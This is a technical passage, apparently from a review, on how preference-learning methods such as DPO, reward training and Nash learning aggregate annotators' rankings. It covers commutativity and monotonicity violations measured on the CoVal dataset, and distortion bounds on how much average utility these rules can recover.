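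### When training has several stages

Developers often train a model on one set of preferences, then use the result as the reference policy when training on a second set. A rule is *commutative* if using the two sets in either order gives the same policy. DPO and proportional Borda are commutative because each set multiplies the reference probabilities by fixed factors. Bayesian updating works the same way, with the reference policy as the prior and the annotators' rankings as evidence.

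Training in stages can give a different policy from training on the pooled data, even when the stages commute. Duplicating every annotator in a dataset leaves the Bradley–Terry strengths and the DPO policy unchanged. But training on the original dataset twice multiplies the policy by the same factors a second time. Proportional Borda with a fixed η gives the same policy either way.

Nash learning is not commutative, because the factor for each response depends on the policy as well as the annotators. Suppose one dataset has a single annotator, who ranks A≻B≻C, and another has three annotators whose rankings form an even cycle. Starting from equal probabilities, training on the cycle first changes nothing, and training on the single ranking then gives A most of the probability. In the opposite order, A already has most of the probability before training on the cycle, so C gains because it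 beats A in the cycle. At τ = 1/8, C's final probability is 1.6% in the first order and 5.9% in the second.

The issue could also affect methods that update the policy in several steps. Holliday and colleagues point to *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which anchors each update to an earlier version. If new preference data arrive between updates, the final policy may depend on which group of annotators provided data first.

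### How often the rules fail on the CoVal data

Holliday and colleagues looked for violations in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built to study disagreement. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt. To make the responses differ, the team had a model generate various views of the ideal answer and then write responses that reflected them.

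The version that Holliday and colleagues used contains 1,399 profiles, each with four responses, and averages about 17 annotators per profile. Some prompts have two profiles, because participants ranked the responses once for themselves and once for the world. The reference policies came from three openly available models, Mistral Nemo, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. For each profile, the team calculated each model's probability of writing each of the four responses in full, then scaled the four probabilities to add up to 1.

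These reference probabilities are often extremely uneven. A long response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words or word fragments, so small differences multiply, and one response may be millions of times as likely as the others. As a result, one annotator often cannot affect the outcome. The main results therefore include only *sensitive* profiles, in which a change by one annotator can move a response's probability by at least one percentage point. The table shows how many of these contain a violation of at least that size:

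| Test | Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, monotonicity | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 172 (3.5%) |
| Nash learning, involvement | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
| DPO, involvement | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |

Nash learning used τ = 0.01 and DPO used β = 0.1. As a share of all usable profiles, the rates are between 0.4% and 1.7%. Holliday and colleagues prefer the higher figures, because rare violations are not very reassuring if they are rare because single annotators seldom matter. Both sets of figures are useful, since the higher ones describe how the rule behaves when an individual has influence, and the lower ones are closer to the chance that a developer would run into the problem.

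No monotonicity violations remained at τ = 0.05, well below the theoretical threshold of 1/8 that guarantees their absence. That threshold covers the worst possible profile and reference policy, so a developer may be able to use a weaker penalty in practice.

The median violation was mostly between 5 and 10 percentage points, but some were much larger. In one profile, with Mistral Nemo as the reference, adding an annotator who ranked response b first lowered b's probability under DPO from 87% to 27%. The tenth power is a large part of the reason, because it lets a drop of about a quarter in b's strength relative to its rivals cause a fall this large. In another profile, adding an annotator who ranked a response last raised its probability from 7% to nearly 100%.

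DPO's large failures depend on uneven reference policies. When the reference gave all four responses equal probability, the team found only negligible involvement violations for DPO, but still found large ones for Nash learning. In one Nash learning case, a response's probability fell from 23% to 4% after someone ranked it first. The overall pattern was similar when the reference policies were moderately less uneven.

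Commutativity failed far more often. At τ = 0.01, between 18% and 21% of all profiles could be split into two groups such that reversing the order of training on them changed the Nash policy by at least one percentage point. The true rate may be higher, because the experiment did not cover every split. Among these profiles, the median change was at least 35 percentage points for every model. In one case, reversing the order switched the policy from almost always producing one response to almost always producing another.

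CoVal deliberately uses prompts about contested values, so these rates may not apply to ordinary requests for help with code or writing. The calculations also treat four responses as the only possible ones and ignore how training on one response affects similar ones.

### Do trained models behave this way?

To check the formulas, Holliday and colleagues trained the three models on individual profiles, using a small set of added weights for each. For DPO, they used the 154 to 199 profiles per model in which the formula predicted a noticeable change. The trained probabilities closely matched the predictions, and 65 of the 67 predicted involvement violations appeared in the trained models.

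Training one set of weights on 154 profiles together made DPO follow its formula less closely, because learning from one prompt affected the others. The single-profile runs show that DPO follows its formula when prompts don't affect each other. Real training uses many prompts at once, so a deployed model may not have the same violations.

Nash-MD, run here as pure self-play, matched its theory less well. The largest errors occurred when annotators strongly supported a response that the reference policy almost never produced. The formula gave that response nearly all the probability, but training often favoured another response that was more common at the start. Changing the training settings did not fix this. A likely reason is that self-play learns only from the responses it samples, and it will almost never sample a response with a probability of one in a billion.

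Monotonicity and involvement violations were infrequent and generally small in the Nash-MD models, but at least a third of the predicted commutativity violations appeared, and some were very large. The mismatch between theory and training also weakens the case for Nash learning, because a developer cannot assume that the model has the properties of a maximal lottery if training does not reach the equilibrium.

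Holliday and colleagues are cautious about what the violations mean. One view is that they matter only if they are frequent. Another is that even rare violations suggest something is wrong with how a rule generally picks its results. They think the violations should make developers humbler about how well DPO and Nash learning represent people's preferences, but do not claim that either method is "fundamentally misconceived". They also note that the axioms that single out maximal lotteries are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity, which maximal lotteries violate.

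## How much welfare comparisons can recover

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how much they care. The college-admissions chatbot described by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what this can cost. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and find an answer slightly worse if it mentions Pell Grants, while the other 20% need that information. On a scale from 0 to 1, with numbers invented for illustration, the two answers might be worth:

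| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With grant information | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Without it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the one without grant information gets 80% of the votes. It is the Borda winner and gets the higher reward, although its average utility is lower.

Complete rankings don't solve the problem. Suppose each of the 19 annotators values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. The response with the highest total utility then depends on how much they value their second choice, which the rankings do not record:

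| Value of a second choice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for everyone | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 8 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 if it is C, 0.2 otherwise | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10 |

In the last row, average utility gives the order C≻B≻A, which is also the majority's preference on every pair, but Borda elects B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist and that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

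### When Borda agrees with average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which Borda ranks responses by average utility. For each response, take the difference between one person's utility and the population's average. These differences must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, with a mild requirement that small gaps can occur. The chance that y beats z then depends only on the gap between their averages, and in the same way for every pair, so a response with a higher average does at least as well against every opponent.

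Careless errors might satisfy this condition, but disagreement between groups with opposing preferences does not. For example, a low-income student values the answer with grant information 0.4 above its average and the other answer 0.4 below its average, so we can work out either difference from the other.

The paper also shows that a response's Borda score is its average percentile, meaning the share of responses that a person likes less, averaged across people. This leaves out how strongly people prefer a response, so someone's favourite gets the same percentile whether it changes their life or is barely better than the rest. If a person's utilities follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, Borda gives less weight to very high and very low values than an average of utilities would.

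### What noisy choices reveal

People do not always choose the response they value more, and their inconsistency carries some information about strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that annotator i chooses y over z with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big),$$

where utilities lie between 0 and 1. The parameter η (which they write as β) describes how sharply choices follow utility. When η is close to 0, people choose almost at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose what they value more. At η = 4.6, someone comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

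In the grant example, high-income students often choose against their slight preference, while low-income students rarely do. The answer with grant information therefore wins a majority when η is below about 5. At η = 5, 62% of high-income students choose the answer without it, 99% of low-income students choose the answer with it, and the total vote is almost exactly even.

But an even vote does not show which answer has the higher average utility. At η = 5, each of these populations would produce one:

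- The students in the example, for whom grant information raises average utility by 0.1.
- A mirror image, in which 80% slightly prefer to see the information and 20% strongly prefer not to, so including it lowers average utility by 0.1.
- A population that is indifferent between the answers.

The difficulty comes from the shape of the logistic curve. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the utility gap, we could calculate the average gap from the win rate. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A low-income student's gap is nine times a high-income student's, but it moves the probability only four times as far from one half, so four times as many high-income students cancel it out. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any curve other than a straight line, two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities.

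### Distortion

Even if nobody can identify the best response for certain, a rule may still guarantee a reasonable share of the achievable utility. *Distortion* measures that guarantee. Let W(π) be the population's average utility from policy π, and let f(D) be the policy that rule f produces from unlimited comparisons by a population D. Then

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{D}\; \frac{\max_\pi W(\pi)}{W(f(D))}.$$

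A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the rule always delivers at least half of the best possible average.

Earlier research on distortion mostly assumed that people always choose what they value more. Under that assumption, as Gölz and colleagues recount, the distortion of any rule that picks a single winner grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses, and Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. Plurality does best by this measure, although few voting theorists would recommend it.

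Randomising reduces distortion to roughly the square root of the number of alternatives. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact distortion values for randomised positional rules. With few alternatives, these values are much lower than the general bounds and would lead to choosing different rules. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) shows that if utilities are linear in d known features, a randomised rule can achieve distortion of order √d, however many alternatives there are.

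With noisy choices, the guarantee no longer worsens as responses are added. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

for every number of responses. Nash learning, which seeks a maximal lottery, achieves exactly this. Without a KL penalty, reward training elects the Borda winner, and its distortion is above D(η) but at most D(η)². DPO has the same distortion as reward training in this analysis. Their formulas give:

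| η | Best response chosen over worst | Nash learning | Reward training, at least | Reward training, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

At η = 4.6, Nash learning therefore guarantees 43% of the best possible average utility in the worst case, while reward training guarantees between 18% and 32%. In the grant example with η above 5, both methods follow the majority because there are only two responses, so they have the same ratio of 1.2.

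### Where the bounds come from

The limit on all rules comes from a population that splits 50–50 on every comparison, so a rule that sees one comparison per person can only guess which response has the highest average utility. With η = 4.6 and a large number of responses, about 2.3% of this population value one special response at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The special response has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, which gives the ratio of 2.34.

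The example also shows a weakness of distortion as a measure. The loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ratio is large because every response is nearly worthless. A developer who cares about the size of the loss would need a different guarantee.

If each person makes several comparisons, a rule could in principle find the special response from patterns in individuals' answers. But the limit still applies to any rule that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. Borda and maximal lotteries both do this.

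The guarantee for Nash learning comes from placing a straight-line limit on the logistic curve. For utilities between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u(y)-u(z))\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,u(y) - \ell\,u(z)\big), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}.$$

L is the curve's slope at zero, and ℓ is the slope of the line joining its points at 0 and η. Because the right side is linear, averaging over people replaces individual utilities with average ones. The Nash policy wins at least half the votes against any other policy, including the best policy π\*, so the averaged right side cannot be negative. Therefore L·W(π_Nash) ≥ ℓ·W(π\*), and the distortion is at most L/ℓ = D(η).

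A Borda winner may lose to the best response, so the same argument does not work for it directly. But it wins at least half its votes against the average opponent. The proof therefore compares the Borda winner with the average opponent, then the average opponent with the best response. It applies the straight-line limit to each comparison, so the upper bound is D(η)².

### Staying close to the reference policy

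With a KL penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that is at least as close to the reference policy as its own. This holds for any reference policy, regardless of how often annotators compare each pair. Reward training loses its guarantee under the penalty, and its distortion can grow exponentially with η.

For example, take three responses and η = 4.6:

| | a | b | c |
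|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose c appears 200 times as often in the comparisons as a or b does. The rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on their results against c. Because of the small group's support, b wins 4.9% of its comparisons with c, while a wins 4.6%. Reward training therefore gives b a higher reward than a, although 70% of people would choose a over b.

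This does no harm if the policy can produce c, which has the highest reward. But if the reference policy almost never produces c and splits its output between a and b, the KL limit can restrict the trained policy to a and b. Reward training then puts almost all the probability on b, and average utility is about a fifth of what a would give. Nash learning compares a with b directly and selects a.

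The loss can be worse if the two responses in a comparison are not independent draws from one distribution. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward training then has no upper limit at any η. They point out that Chatbot Arena oversamples new and highly ranked models and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the resulting votes, so its top model may not be the most useful on average.

Their exponential example relies on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy generates. They left open whether reward training does much better when the two distributions match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues return to the exponential bound, focusing on this mismatch. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a reward can be, and describe RLHF in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

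Nash learning's guarantee has its own gap, because it applies to the exact equilibrium, which self-play often missed in Holliday and colleagues' tests.

### Different answers for different groups

All these bounds assume that everyone gets the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead let the policy depend on which of several overlapping groups a user belongs to. Their method needs only one comparison per person, and as data accumulate, the upper bound on its distortion approaches D(η) for every group at once. If the members of a group share a favourite that the policy can produce, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the grant example, a chatbot that knew each student's income group could give each group the answer it prefers.

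One test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. After training on one simulated comparison per person, the method's distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning, which trains one policy for everyone, was worse for that group than no training.

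The simulated people always chose the coffee they rated higher, which makes η infinite and the theoretical bound useless. Ordinary Nash learning still came within 28% of the benchmark for the worst-off group, so results on real ratings can be far better than worst-case bounds. The team chose the groups partly by judgment after looking at a separate sample of the ratings, so other groups might benefit less.

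### Asking for more than one choice

Asking each person more questions can reveal what pooled single comparisons hide. In the grant example at η = 5, suppose each student compares the two answers several times and makes a fresh, independent choice each time:

| Population | Same choice twice | Grant information three times | No grant information three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The students in the example | 62% | 24% | 19% |
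| The mirror image | 62% | 19% | 24% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Two answers per person show that the population is divided, and a third shows which side cares more. Real people remember their earlier choices, so a developer would need to ask about different pairs and assume something about how preferences on those pairs are related.

Halpern and colleagues describe two 2026 papers that take this approach, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues. Both assume that utilities are linear in known features. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume Bradley–Terry choices, while Ge and colleagues assume that people always choose what they value more. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each set of preferences is. A developer could then maximise goals other than average utility. For instance, if one response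 is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, their averages are equal, but maximising the product of people's utilities favours the first.

Another option is to ask annotators for the best of three responses, which can distinguish groups with identical pairwise counts. For example, if two annotators rank A≻B≻C and C≻B≻A, neither would choose B, but if another two rank B≻A≻C and C≻A≻B, neither would choose A. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that such questions reveal essentially the whole distribution of preferences in a model with hidden utilities and certain structural conditions.

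Echenique and colleagues use response times, which take no extra effort to record, as evidence of strength of preference. They assume that the time a choice takes depends on how much the person cares about it. That link could be weak when people compare long responses, because reading speed and interruptions also affect the time.

The most direct approach is to ask for ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's utilities by least squares recovers the average utility of each response, which in the grant example is 0.60 with grant information and 0.50 without it. This works only if the ratings measure utility and everyone uses the scale in the same way. Otherwise, someone who uses the whole scale has more influence than someone who stays near the middle. Ratings are also easy to exaggerate. If every high-income student rated the answers 0 and 1 instead of 0.5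 and 0.6, the averages would become 0.20 and 0.82.

### Can we compare utilities between people?

A long-standing objection to average utility is that it has no clear meaning. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of their preferences but gives them ten times the influence on the average. If nothing a person does can show which scale is right, adding up different people's utilities is arbitrary.

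Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone has the same η. Two people with the same choice probabilities then have the same utility gap, so utility gaps can be compared across people by how consistently they choose. But a person may also choose consistently because they are careful, even if their utility gap is small. Suppose the low-income students have a gap of only 0.1 between the two answers but an η of 45. They would still choose the answer with grant information 99% of the time, but average utility would now be 0.06 higher with the answer that leaves it out. Even unlimited comparisons from every student could not distinguish this case from the original one.

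One reply is that rough comparisons are often enough. Most people would agree that finding out how to pay for college matters more than skipping an irrelevant paragraph. In the original example, including the information gives the higher average as long as the low-income students' gap is above 0.4. We estimated that gap at 0.9, so our estimate could be more than twice the true value without changing the conclusion.

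Another reply is that a voting rule can compare people even if it doesn't use utilities. The Borda count, for example, gives one place in a ranking the same weight for everyone. Its defenders can answer that the equal weight represents equal influence rather than equal benefit, and people who distrust all measurements of welfare may prefer a rule that works this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 reduces that danger, because no one's utilities for two options can differ by more than 1, but it also limits how much a life-changing benefit can count.

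The distortion bounds hold for every assignment of utilities between 0 and 1 that fits the comparisons, so a developer doesn't need to know anyone's utilities to use them. People who disagree about the right assignment can still accept the same guarantee, as long as they agree that η is the same for everyone. A developer cannot confirm that from pooled comparisons.
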